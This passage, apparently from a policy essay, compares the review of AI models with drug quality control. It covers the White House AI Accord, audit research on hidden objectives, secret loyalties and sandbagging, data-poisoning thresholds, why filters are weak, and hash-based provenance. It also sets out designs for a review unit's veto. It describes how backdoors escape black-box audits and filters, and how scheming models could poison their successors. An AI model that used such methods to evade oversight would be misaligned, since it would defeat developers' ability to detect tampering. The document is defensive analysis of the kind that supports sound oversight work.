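| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and ensure that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies have agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year, but Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies promise only to "aim" for a board committee meeting.

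All of this is voluntary. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said it involved a great deal of self-policing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The most detailed criticism comes from Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin notes that the signers "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words from an enforceable agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken a promise worded that way. The Accord uses the firmer "will" only for the companies' promise to meet regularly to work on standards. Martin finds the Accord less detailed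 than the voluntary commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023.

Martin also doubts that it changes the companies' incentives. Anthropic's leaked prospectus showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. A company losing that much has strong reasons to release its next model promptly, and a safety team that wants a delay must argue against them. The December deadlines partly address the criticism, because anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but they don't address the larger point about enforcement.

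### Whether the new teams can block anything

The Accord does not give the internal teams the power to block a release, a training run or a data lot. A team is supposed to check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it identifies. If an executive decides to release the model first and fix the problem later, the team can report this to the board committee. The committee is supposed to see that the company fixes the problem, but the Accord does not give it an explicit veto either.

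A company could still go further by using its roadmap, due by 31 December, to require the internal team's signature before a checkpoint moves from training to internal use, and again before release. Duball's summary of the Accord mentions "sufficiently empowering relevant oversight personnel". One company might take that phrase as a reason to require these signatures, but another could satisfy it by giving its team access to a dashboard.

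Emergent began production at its vaccine plant even though auditors had already found most of the important faults there. AI companies could similarly release models with known problems if the teams that find those problems cannot stop a release.

The external auditors may be more independent than the teams, but the Accord does not guarantee that. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, complains that the Accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). A company could hire the same firm that designed its controls, or give an auditor so narrow a scope that a favorable report provides little assurance. The objection is sound, although Schellman sells such audits and would gain from stricter standards.

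The court supervising Ranbaxy used a better arrangement, in which the FDA received the outside expert's reports at the same time as the company. Under the Accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. The committee might be diligent, but the Accord has no similar safeguard against directors who want to hide a bad finding.

### When the government withdrew two models

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop an AI company from offering a model even without a licensing law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode.

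An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and according to Lawfare's analysis, the result is a licensing system in practice.

The withdrawal was closer to a drug recall than to a quality unit's refusal, because customers already had access to the models. As a hold, it had a great advantage over any of the companies' own arrangements, because Anthropic's executives could not override it or dismiss the officials responsible. It also took effect quickly, unlike the seizure at GlaxoSmithKline's Cidra plant.

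A company facing the FDA, however, can read the regulations in advance and contest the agency's view in court, as Barr did over retesting. The rules for AI models are much less clear. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Developers and the public therefore have little basis to judge whether a hold is due to a danger in the model or some other dispute with the company.

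The government would also need to know that something was wrong. Officials who test a finished model for a few weeks may find dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks or biology, but they would not usually see who had changed the training data or why. If someone had trained the model to serve the interests of the government or a senior official, the people with the power to withdraw it might not want to.

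## What a reviewer can detect in training data and checkpoints

A reviewer who can block a model still has to detect problems in it. Evidence can come from the finished model's behavior, its internals, or the record of how the developer made it. The heparin investigators had rough equivalents of all three: a potency test of the drug's effect, chemical analysis of its structure, and suppliers' records.

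In one respect, a model is easier to test than a batch of tablets. Testing doesn't use it up, and every exact copy has the same weights, so a reviewer can't happen to sample only the good ones. But a model can receive a practically unlimited variety of inputs, and a hidden behavior may appear in response to very few of them.

Researchers call a test "black-box" if the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs, and "white-box" if the auditor can also examine its weights and internal activity. They usually evaluate both kinds of test by planting a hidden behavior in a model and seeing whether auditors can find it without being told what it is.

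### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. The model exploited flaws in the systems that score answers during training, which gave it odd habits such as recommending bottled water too often. The teams did not know the objective or how the model had acquired it.

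Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they searched the data, examined the model's internals and tried unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and it did not find the objective. One failure is weak evidence that access made the difference, because that team may have been less skilled or less lucky.

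Human teams can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave it to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent with chat, data-search and white-box tools found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea. When Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. White-box tools and a search of the training data by meaning were key to success. Anthropic had used this exercise while developing the agents, so the figures may overstate their ability.

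### Questioning the model

Black-box tests can work well if the model doesn't hide what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They prepared three models that openly sabotaged the company's work and two that did not. An automated tool produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor, given two hours, then judged all five models correctly.

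The tool's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The tool had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but this evidence disappeared when it summarized thousands of conversations. The auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A reviewer therefore needs the raw test results and enough time to read some of them. Treutlein and colleagues did not test models that tried to conceal their sabotage.

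Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied a case much closer to the one that worries AI developers. Their models secretly favored a particular politician, but only under narrow conditions. They compared auditors who had different amounts of information:

- At the lowest level, auditors knew only that a model might have a hidden objective.
- At the next, they knew that it might have a secret loyalty.
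- At the third, they also knew the conditions that would activate the loyalty, but not whom it favored.
- At the fourth, they knew the beneficiary but not the conditions.
- At the highest, they knew both.

Five methods of questioning detected nothing at the three lower levels. When the auditors knew the beneficiary, the best result for any method on any model was 5 answers out of 30 (17 percent), and many combinations of method and model still detected nothing. An automated auditor, which held 20 longer conversations with each model at each level, could not reliably distinguish altered models from unaltered ones until it knew both facts.

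These samples are small, so a method that detects nothing in 30 independent attempts could still have a true success rate of almost 10 percent. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). But the loyalty was strong enough to matter, appearing in about 70 percent of separate test conversations that met its conditions.

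Even with full knowledge, the auditors did not get clear results. In the automated audits at this level, the three main altered models showed the behavior 40 to 50 percent of the time. But the smallest unaltered model gave answers that looked loyal in 70 percent of its audits, because the prompts were extreme and easily steered it. An auditor who saw only those answers could have rejected a sound model.

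Comparing results across politicians made the altered model easier to detect. When Lamerton and Roger repeated one audit with four other politicians in place of the true beneficiary, the altered model stood out on three of four measures. A reviewer with a specific tip from an employee could use this approach to check it. Without a tip, testing 1,000 possible beneficiaries under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take two million conversations.

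False alarms were an even larger problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Britain's AI Security Institute. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during tests. After up to 160 hours of combined work, including some white-box tests, they classified only one model correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging, because harmless quirks had made those models look suspicious.

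The auditors then had up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models. This let them identify the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than flipping a coin would do on average. People waiting for a reviewer's decisions would soon lose confidence in a reviewer with this record.

Taylor and colleagues had more success removing sandbagging than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer could still use such training to measure a model's abilities more accurately without first deciding whether it was sandbagging. The method would be harder to use against secret loyalties, because a reviewer would need to know which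 behavior to correct.

### Examining the internals

White-box tools might reveal information that a model conceals in conversation. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a second AI model to answer plain-language questions about the first model's internal activity. The method retrieved information from models that had learned to deny having it.

In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) expect black-box tests to miss many hidden behaviors but think white-box methods can often find them. The largest comparison so far, *AuditBench*, gives a less clear picture. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. In each attempt, an AI agent investigated a model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The attempt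 counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best black-box tool, which used another model to write a wide range of prompts, raised this to 58 percent. None of the white-box tools did as well. One of them, intended to make the model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because models reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

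White-box tools helped in some cases. One group of models was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this once in 16 attempts with chat alone, and eight times when it also had a tool that listed concepts active inside the model. Two black-box tools did better, with 15 successes each.

The disagreement with the 2025 exercise may be smaller than it looks. The winning human teams had training data as well as white-box tools, while the agent in *AuditBench* did not have the data. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often made poor use of the evidence its tools produced. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger auditor might do better with the same tools.

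Success depended heavily on how the hidden behavior got into the model. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest, where most tools did no better than ordinary chat. A release reviewer who doesn't know how a saboteur introduced the behavior can't know which rate to expect. The ten guesses also make the results look stronger than they would be in practice, since a reviewer would have to investigate all ten before blocking a release.

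How well an auditing method works also depends on the behavior it is used to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested auditors on medical models with planted biases. Three white-box methods helped the auditors uncover racial bias, but one of them made the auditors less successful at finding age bias than they were with black-box tests alone. A reviewer could reasonably use several tools and take a positive result seriously, but a clean result from any of them is weak evidence that a model is safe.

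### Screening the training data

Lamerton and Roger got better results from examining the training data than from examining the model. They took 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. They gave it no information about the loyalty or its beneficiary.

| Share of the data that was altered | Altered examples expected in a sample of 100 | Examples rated 5 | Of those, altered |
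|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | about 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | about 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | about 3 | 3 | 1 |

These counts are so small that a single different rating would change the percentages a lot. The expected numbers suggest that the screen gave its top rating to fewer than half of the altered examples. But a reviewer doesn't need to find them all, because one clearly suspicious example is enough reason to quarantine a data lot and ask where it came from.

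The screen also gave its top rating to six ordinary conversations among the 300 examples in the three samples. At that rate, a set of a million examples would produce about 20,000 false alarms. A reviewer could not read that many conversations before a release and would have to rely on samples or a more precise screen. Some altered data also escapes screening altogether.

Sampling worked here because the altered examples made up a fairly large share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that such examples can be far rarer in pretraining. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The planted documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but 250 were enough at every model size tested.

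The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to corrupt. If the number needed stays roughly constant, a larger data set only makes the planted documents harder to find.

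Random sampling would be almost useless for finding so few documents. If the ordinary documents were about as long as the planted ones, the 13-billion-parameter model's training set would contain roughly 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2 percent chance of seeing any of the 250 planted ones.

Producing gibberish is a much simpler behavior than a secret loyalty, which may need many more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test models as large as today's leading ones, or whether the behavior would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a planted behavior. Their result suggests that an attacker might need little data, but it doesn't establish that 250 documents could make a leading model disloyal.

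### Why a filter is a weak gate

A developer could run an automatic filter over all the data instead of sampling it. But if an attacker planted 10,000 documents and the filter caught 97.5 percent of them, 250 would remain, which was enough in the experiments. A better filter only raises the number an attacker must plant. If it caught 99.9 percent, an attacker could still get 250 documents through by planting 250,000.

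Banerjee and Aarne made a similar calculation for a hypothetical model with five trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. An attacker facing a filter that is 99.9 percent effective would need to plant about 287 million tokens, only 0.00029 percent of the training text.

Real filters also remove good data. If a filter wrongly flagged 1 percent of a data set of a billion documents, it would flag ten million harmless documents along with the 9,750 planted ones, so only about one flagged document in a thousand would be malicious. A stricter filter would discard more useful text and could make the model worse, so researchers would have a legitimate reason to ask for a looser one.

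A filter would be more useful if someone investigated what it caught. Nearly 10,000 related malicious documents would be strong evidence of an attack. If the software deletes them and training continues, the developer loses that evidence and trains on the 250 that got through. When the filter finds a cluster of suspicious documents, the developer could instead hold the whole data lot and check the rest of the material from the same source, as drug makers check related batches after a failure.

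The filter also needs checking, because an insider could weaken it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting samples known to be malicious, which a working filter should catch. If they get through, someone may have compromised the filter. Drug laboratories similarly check their instruments with standard solutions. But no filter can catch data that someone adds after it has run, so a reviewer also needs to know that the data used in training is the same data that passed the checks.

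### Recording where the data came from

A reviewer could check whether anyone had altered an approved data lot by recording the lot's hash and calculating it again just before training. A hash is a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Identical files have the same hash, but changing even one character produces a completely different one. With a modern method, it is practically impossible to find a different file with the same hash.

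This works only if an attacker, including an insider, can't replace the recorded hash as well. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, which lets people add and read records but not change or delete them. They also recommend requiring more than one person to authorize any change to a data set, and recalculating the hashes regularly.

Before training, developers usually remove duplicates, filter out some documents, reformat others and combine sources in chosen proportions. Each step produces a new file with a new hash, so the original hash no longer matches the data in use. A transformation log links the two by recording every change. If the log includes the hashes before and after each step, a reviewer can rerun a simple step, such as removing duplicates, and check that the output matches the recorded hash. An unexplained extra file would stand out, much as an unexpectedly high yield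 does in a drug plant.

The record should also state the source of each item, including the address and collection date for web text and the model that wrote each example for synthetic data. A model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to its successor by writing training examples that might look harmless. If a developer later discovers that a model was compromised, the record would show which data lots contain examples it wrote and which newer models trained on them. Drug makers use distribution records for a similar purpose when they recall a batch.

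A matching hash shows that the data set in use is the one that was approved, but not that the data is good. A malicious data set would match its recorded hash just as a clean one would, much as contaminated heparin could come in a sealed drum with correct paperwork. The reviewer still has to judge whether the data set deserved approval.

### Matching the deployed model to the approved one

Hashes are most useful once training has finished, because the weights then stop changing. The reviewer can record the hash of the approved checkpoint, and staff can compare it with the hash of the model served to users. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned that an attacker could train a corrupted model separately and substitute it for the real one. They recommend cryptographic signatures on checkpoints, which show who approved them, and repeated checks after release, ideally through hardware that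 the operators can't easily manipulate.

Developers often compress a model before deployment to make it cheaper to run. The compressed copy has a different hash, so it would need its own test results and approval, with a record linking it to the original checkpoint. The hash of the weights doesn't cover the system prompt. In 2025, someone at xAI changed how Grok behaved by editing its prompt, and a comparison of weights would not have shown this. The approved record would have to include the prompt and any software that affects the model's answers.

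With these additions, the check at deployment could be stronger than its equivalent in a drug plant. An AI reviewer can establish that the weights in use are exactly those the auditors examined, whereas a quality unit cannot prove that every tablet in a batch is identical to the ones it tested.

### Why a training run is harder to verify than a drug batch

During training, the weights change after every small group of examples, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. A developer can record the hash of each saved checkpoint. This would expose a later substitution of the checkpoint, but it would not show that the approved data and procedure had produced it.

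A fuller record would contain everything needed to follow each update: the weights before and after, the data used, the settings, the random choices and the intermediate calculations. Banerjee and Aarne expect that storing all this would be impractical. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of two bytes each, and training consists of 100,000 updates. Saving the weights after every update would require 200 petabytes, or about 200,000 one-terabyte drives, not counting the other information.

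The developer could save fewer checkpoints and let the reviewer repeat the training between them, but two runs with the same data and settings usually don't produce exactly the same weights. Thousands of chips work at once, and the order of their calculations varies slightly, which changes the rounding. These rounding differences can grow because each update builds on the previous one. If the reviewer's weights don't match the developer's, the cause could be rounding or tampering.

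Drug makers have less of this problem because they don't need two batches to match molecule for molecule. A second batch made by the same process should meet the same specifications, which describe most of what matters about the drug. But two AI models could get nearly the same scores on every standard test while only one had a secret loyalty, so the reviewer would need a much closer match than a drug maker does. Current training methods don't reliably produce one.

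Crude damage to the weights would still be visible as a sudden drop in performance, because developers routinely measure how well each checkpoint predicts text. A carefully trained replacement might not cause such a drop. Banerjee and Aarne see promise in training methods that give exactly the same result each time, so that an independent auditor could repeat a run, but they say this needs more research. Such methods might also slow training, which would make developers reluctant to adopt them.

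Even with repeatable training, checking a whole pretraining run could take as much compute as the original. A reviewer could instead repeat a few randomly chosen parts, but if someone had tampered with one part out of 1,000, repeating 50 would give only a 5 percent chance of finding it. Post-training is often much shorter, so a reviewer might be able to repeat more of it. But in some post-training, the model learns from answers it generates itself, which are partly random. The developer would also have to save those answers and their scores so that the reviewer could repeat the same run.

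## How a veto over training data and checkpoints could work

Since nobody can fully verify a training run afterwards, a reviewer has good reason to control what goes into it. Separate proposals already cover most parts of a veto system. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorize every change to training data and every deployment of a new model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group of employees test each advanced model and a separate board then decide whether the company may use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders could check a developer's safety claims. In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, Schons, a physician who has worked in clinical trials, finds that few of the independent parties with leverage over a new drug have counterparts in AI development.

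A developer could combine these ideas in a separate review unit, modeled on a drug maker's quality unit, with the power to reject any data lot or checkpoint.

### One training run, from data to checkpoint

Suppose a developer has a pretrained model and plans 30 days of post-training to turn it into a coding agent. The researchers write a plan that lists the data lots, the training software and its settings, and the programs that will score the model's answers. The review unit must approve the plan before the run starts. The scoring programs matter as much as the data because changing which answers earn high scores changes what the model learns.

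The plan calls for 60 data lots. Contractors wrote some of them and an older model generated the rest. Each lot goes into write-once storage that the training machines can't read, and software records its hash and source. Reviewers filter the lots, read samples and check where the material came from. They approve 58, reject one because the contractor can't say which model produced its examples, and hold another while they look into a cluster of odd conversations about one politician. The researchers may offer replacements, which go through the same checks.

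To approve a lot, the unit adds the lot's hash to a list and signs the list with a cryptographic key that only the unit holds. Before loading any data, the training software calculates the data's hash and stops if that hash isn't on the list. An engineer could bypass this check by editing the software, so the unit also has to approve the software, and someone outside the research team has to administer the machines that enforce the check.

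On the night of day 12, the run crashes. An engineer restarts it from the last checkpoint with a newer version of one scoring program and doesn't record the change. The software allows this because engineers often need to repair scoring programs at short notice. But every morning an automatic check compares the running job with the approved plan, and it finds the mismatch.

This is a deviation, whatever the engineer's motive. The unit puts every checkpoint saved since the restart on hold. Training can continue at the developer's risk, much as Emergent made vaccine before anyone knew whether it worked. If the unit later rejects a held checkpoint, the developer will have wasted computing power, but the checkpoint should do no other harm if the training tasks run in an isolated environment.

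The investigators find out who changed the program, how the two versions differ and whether any other run used the new one. If the new version only fixes a known bug, the unit can approve it late and lift the hold. If it also gives full marks to a few hundred answers that the old version failed, and nobody can explain why, the unit rejects the held checkpoints. Good scores on the usual behavior tests would not be enough to release them, just as passing retests alone did not clear a failed batch at Barr. The researchers return to the last checkpoint from before the restart and train again with the approved program.

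If a training run costs $500,000 a day, checks are daily, and an investigation takes three days, the developer loses a little under $2 million when a checkpoint is rejected. With weekly checks, the loss could reach $5 million. Frequent checks make rejection cheaper, so a reviewer will find it easier to insist on.

### Where internal use begins

The finished checkpoint stays in quarantine until the unit approves its use. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. For the review unit, internal deployment in practice begins with the checkpoint's first useful task, such as writing the company's code, producing training data or grading another model's answers. A researcher who wants to label data with a half-trained checkpoint therefore needs approval too.

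The unit therefore needs to give two approvals, one for internal use and one for release. A model that helps to build its successor can tamper with it, which a drug cannot do to the next batch. Stix and colleagues are mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They warn that a scheming model working on AI research could poison data and put back doors into future systems. A model with a secret loyalty could do the same for its beneficiary.

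Approval for internal use can be narrow. The unit might let the model write code that people review, but not let it generate training data for the next model. Stix and colleagues suggest limiting how much critical code an internal system may write autonomously, and specifying which employees may use it and for what. These limits could loosen as evidence accumulates.

Before release, the unit reviews the provenance record, the test results and every deviation. It then signs the hashes of the weights, any compressed copy, the system prompt and the surrounding software. The machines that serve users load only files that match the signed hashes, and automatic checks repeat the comparison after launch. Banerjee and Aarne also propose that the deployment log record who approved the model, what testing it had and how it is supposed to behave.

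AI developers change their products far more often than drug makers. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusions should lapse when something they depend on changes materially, but they acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a material change. A company that edits its system prompt every week would need a fast route for minor edits. An attacker would try to make a major change look minor, so the quality unit should decide which route applies.

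### How models differ from drugs

A drug plant that rejects one batch can usually ship the next, but an AI developer may have only one new leading model, and rejecting it could disrupt the whole company's plans for months. The pressure on a reviewer will probably be greatest at the final checkpoint, which is a good reason to be strict earlier, when reviewing data lots, because rejecting one causes little disruption.

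The reviewer may also face an insider who is planting a secret loyalty in the model, knows the review unit's methods and is willing to spend heavily to get around them. Most drug quality staff spend their time looking for mistakes instead. Schons points out that drug development tests whether a product is safe and isn't designed to account for people who would use it against others. The people who adulterated heparin did set out to beat a test, but apparently only to save money.

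That is a reason to keep some of the methods secret from the people under review. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing knowledge of the data filters among several teams, so that no insider understands the whole system. They acknowledge that this may make the filters worse and that it gives more power to the few people who still understand everything.

When a drug causes harm, it mostly harms the people who take it, but a corrupted model can also harm people who never used it. Customers' willingness to accept a risk therefore justifies approving a model less than a patient's consent justifies giving a drug.

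An AI developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within minutes, much faster than a drug maker can recall tablets. But it can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so the unit should demand more evidence before approving the release of downloadable weights. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo its past work. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne imagine, researchers discover nine months after release that a coding agent is corrupted, and companies have to replace the software it wrote because they can't tell which parts are safe.

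### What independence is worth

Suppose two reviewers check every model and each misses 10 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, a fault gets past both 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that in 20 percent of cases, managers press so hard for release that both reviewers pass everything. Then about 21 percent of faults get through (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01).

| Who is under pressure in 20% of cases | Faults the second reviewer misses when free of pressure | Faults that get through |
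|---|---|---|
| Neither reviewer | 10% | 1% |
| Both | 10% | 20.8% |
| Both | 1% | 20.1% |
| Only the first | 10% | 2.8% |
| Only the first | 50% | 14% |

Replacing the second reviewer with one who is much better at finding faults barely helps if the same managers can pressure both reviewers. Protecting the second reviewer from pressure reduces failures to under 3 percent. Even if a protected reviewer misses half of all faults, they are more useful than a better reviewer whom managers can pressure.

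These numbers are invented, and 10 percent is far too optimistic for well-hidden loyalties. If each reviewer missed 90 percent of them, two independent reviewers would let 81 percent through, and the same pressure would raise this only to about 85 percent. Training one reviewer to miss only half would help much more than removing the pressure, because it would lower the figure to 56 percent even with the pressure. A developer therefore needs better detection more than independence to catch the best-hidden tampering. Independence matters most for faults that a competent person can see, such as a missing record or a mismatched hash. At Cidra and at Emergent's plant, people had found many of the important faults, but production continued anyway.

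### Whom the unit answers to

A review unit that reported to the head of research would have little independence from the people it reviews. Reporting to the chief executive would be better and allow quick decisions, but the chief executive might be the person tampering with the model. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

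A committee of outside directors has less to gain from a corrupted model than executives do, but directors meet only occasionally and know less about the technology. The head of the unit could work with an executive day to day, while only the committee could hire, pay or dismiss the head.

Stix and colleagues prefer outside experts to employees for the board that makes the final decision on internal use, because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest. They caution that even an outside board depends on who can disband or overrule it, and cite OpenAI's previous board as evidence. They also suggest that government officials could make up the board once models become important to national security. Officials would be harder for a company to dismiss, but they would be a poor safeguard if the model was secretly loyal to the government.

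A fixed term would protect the head of the unit from dismissal after an unwelcome decision, but it would also protect a head who was incompetent or rejected models for no good reason. A reasonable compromise is to let the committee dismiss the head at any time but keep every existing hold in force. Before releasing a held model, the successor would have to examine it and sign for the release, with the predecessor's objection attached to the record. Managers would then gain less by firing the head, and the successor would know what they were taking responsibility for.

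The unit also needs staff and computing power that the research department can't take away. According to Schons, drug companies spend roughly 50 to 90 percent of their development costs on safety and quality, while AI companies seem to spend a low single-digit percentage. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the drug figure includes failed candidates and clinical trials, which also test whether a drug works. The closest equivalent to the cost of a review unit is the extra cost of meeting GMP, which Schons puts at no more than about $66 million in a $1 billion program.

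Schons proposes that AI developers spend at least a tenth as much on assurance as on training. A fixed share would stop managers from cutting the unit's budget after a dispute, but it could give the unit too much money in a quiet year and too little during a difficult investigation. The committee could set a minimum and let the unit ask for more.

### Signatures, keys and overrides

A named signer knows that nobody else will take the blame. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign the findings. A committee can draw on more kinds of expertise, and an attacker would have to corrupt more people. Requiring two named signers and letting either block a model could provide some of the benefits of each approach, but it would also mean rejecting more sound models. If each signer wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound models, independently of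 the other, together they reject almost 10 percent.

A company can give the quality unit a veto through a written policy or through control of the cryptographic keys used to sign models. A policy can forbid anyone to deploy a model without the unit's signature, but an executive with access to the servers could do it anyway. If the unit controls the keys, the servers won't load a model it hasn't signed. This provides stronger protection against someone in a hurry and makes a breach obvious, because an engineer would have to disable the check.

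But keys can be lost or stolen, and a key held by one person would be an attractive target. The developer could divide control among five people and require any three of them to sign, so that releases could still be approved if two were unavailable. Splitting control would not stop an executive from copying the weights to machines that don't check signatures, so the company would also need to track where its computing power goes. Brundage and colleagues consider such tracking important at their higher levels of assurance, but technically hard to do well.

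American drug law does not allow managers to override a quality unit. An AI developer could copy this rule, which is simple and leaves nothing to negotiate. But reviewers make mistakes, and a manager who has no legitimate way to challenge a reviewer may look for a more compliant one. If the company allows overrides, it could require the executive to sign a written reason and send it immediately to the board committee and the outside auditor. Waiting a few days before putting the model into use would give the committee and auditor time to act.

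No one should be able to override the unit's veto when it suspects tampering, because the executive asking for the override could be involved. Overrides are easier to defend when the dispute is about an ordinary quality problem that everyone understands. The committee should still count them, because a unit whose vetoes are overridden every month is only advisory in practice.

### Outside inspection and protection for staff

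Brundage and colleagues do not consider an internal audit department independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on its own. They propose four levels of outside audit:

| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test one system for a few weeks, relying heavily on what the company tells them | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
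| 2 | Spend months examining systems, documents and decisions, and interview staff | Sophisticated fraud and hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Monitor the company for years, with access to weights, training data and internal messages | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Verify continuously, with several separate teams and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

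An auditor at the second level could confirm that the review unit had approved a model before release, but would still assume that the company wasn't actively deceiving anyone. That is a poor assumption when the worry is that an executive has planted a secret loyalty in the model. The third level would suit the problem better. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought it might be feasible by early 2027 if companies and funders invested quickly. Even several million dollars a year is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

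Every auditor who can see the weights is another person who might leak them. Auditors could reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and equipment.

The company also usually chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that has caused repeated problems in other industries. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 toward other ways of paying auditors. Until an alternative exists, the board committee should appoint the auditor, and the auditor should be able to report a refusal of access as a bad sign in itself.

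Members of the review unit also need protection. Cheryl Eckard lost her job at GlaxoSmithKline after warning her superiors, and a reviewer at an AI company might also lose shares worth more than their salary. A reviewer whose shares rise when a model ships has a reason to approve it, so the developer should pay the unit in cash or in a broad investment fund. It could also promise a generous payment to anyone it dismisses from the unit.

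A confidential channel to the outside auditor would help staff whose managers ignore them. For the highest level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues propose paying rewards to whistleblowers who reveal undisclosed computing or theft. Companies may fear false accusations and leaks of trade secrets, and both are real risks. But an auditor already bound to confidentiality is a safer recipient than a journalist, so companies have some reason to accept the channel.

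### Standards and expertise

There is no agreed specification for a safe AI model, so a reviewer may have nothing firm to test against. The White House Accord has the same problem. The full definition of the "critical areas" that its new internal controls must monitor was still unsettled in December, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of Semafor's reporting.

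The unit can do much of its work without defining safety. A reviewer can establish whether the researchers used only approved data, whether they followed the plan, and whether the deployed model matches the approved one. A failure in any of these is a reason to hold a model even if it seems to behave well, just as a drug can be illegal because of how the company made it.

This reply is incomplete, because a developer could follow a bad plan perfectly. The company would also have to write its own limits on the model's behavior before training and have the unit approve them, so that researchers couldn't relax them after seeing the results. Schons recommends borrowing the statistical methods of drug trials. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 well-funded teams could get a dangerous ability out of a model, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. At $1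 million an attempt, that would cost about $3 billion.

Few developers would pay that much for a single test. Schons's other, more practical suggestion is to approve a model only for the uses its tests cover, as regulators approve a drug for particular patients. This approach suits general-purpose chatbots badly, but it would work for internal use, where the developer controls what the model does.

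The people who built a model usually understand it best, and a reviewer who knows less may miss problems or raise foolish objections. The unit therefore has to pay enough to attract good researchers. It can also question the builders and ask them to run tests, as long as the builders don't make the decision.

There are few such experts, and many own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other specialists contribute if they disclose their holdings. They suggest that people who have recently left a developer could work on a narrow technical part of an audit without leading it. A review unit could use the same arrangement for researchers who transfer from the training team.

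More expertise won't enable the unit to catch all poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned examples an AI judge failed to filter out even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. The unit can do more about such data by checking who supplied it than by reading it more carefully.

### Competitors and regulators

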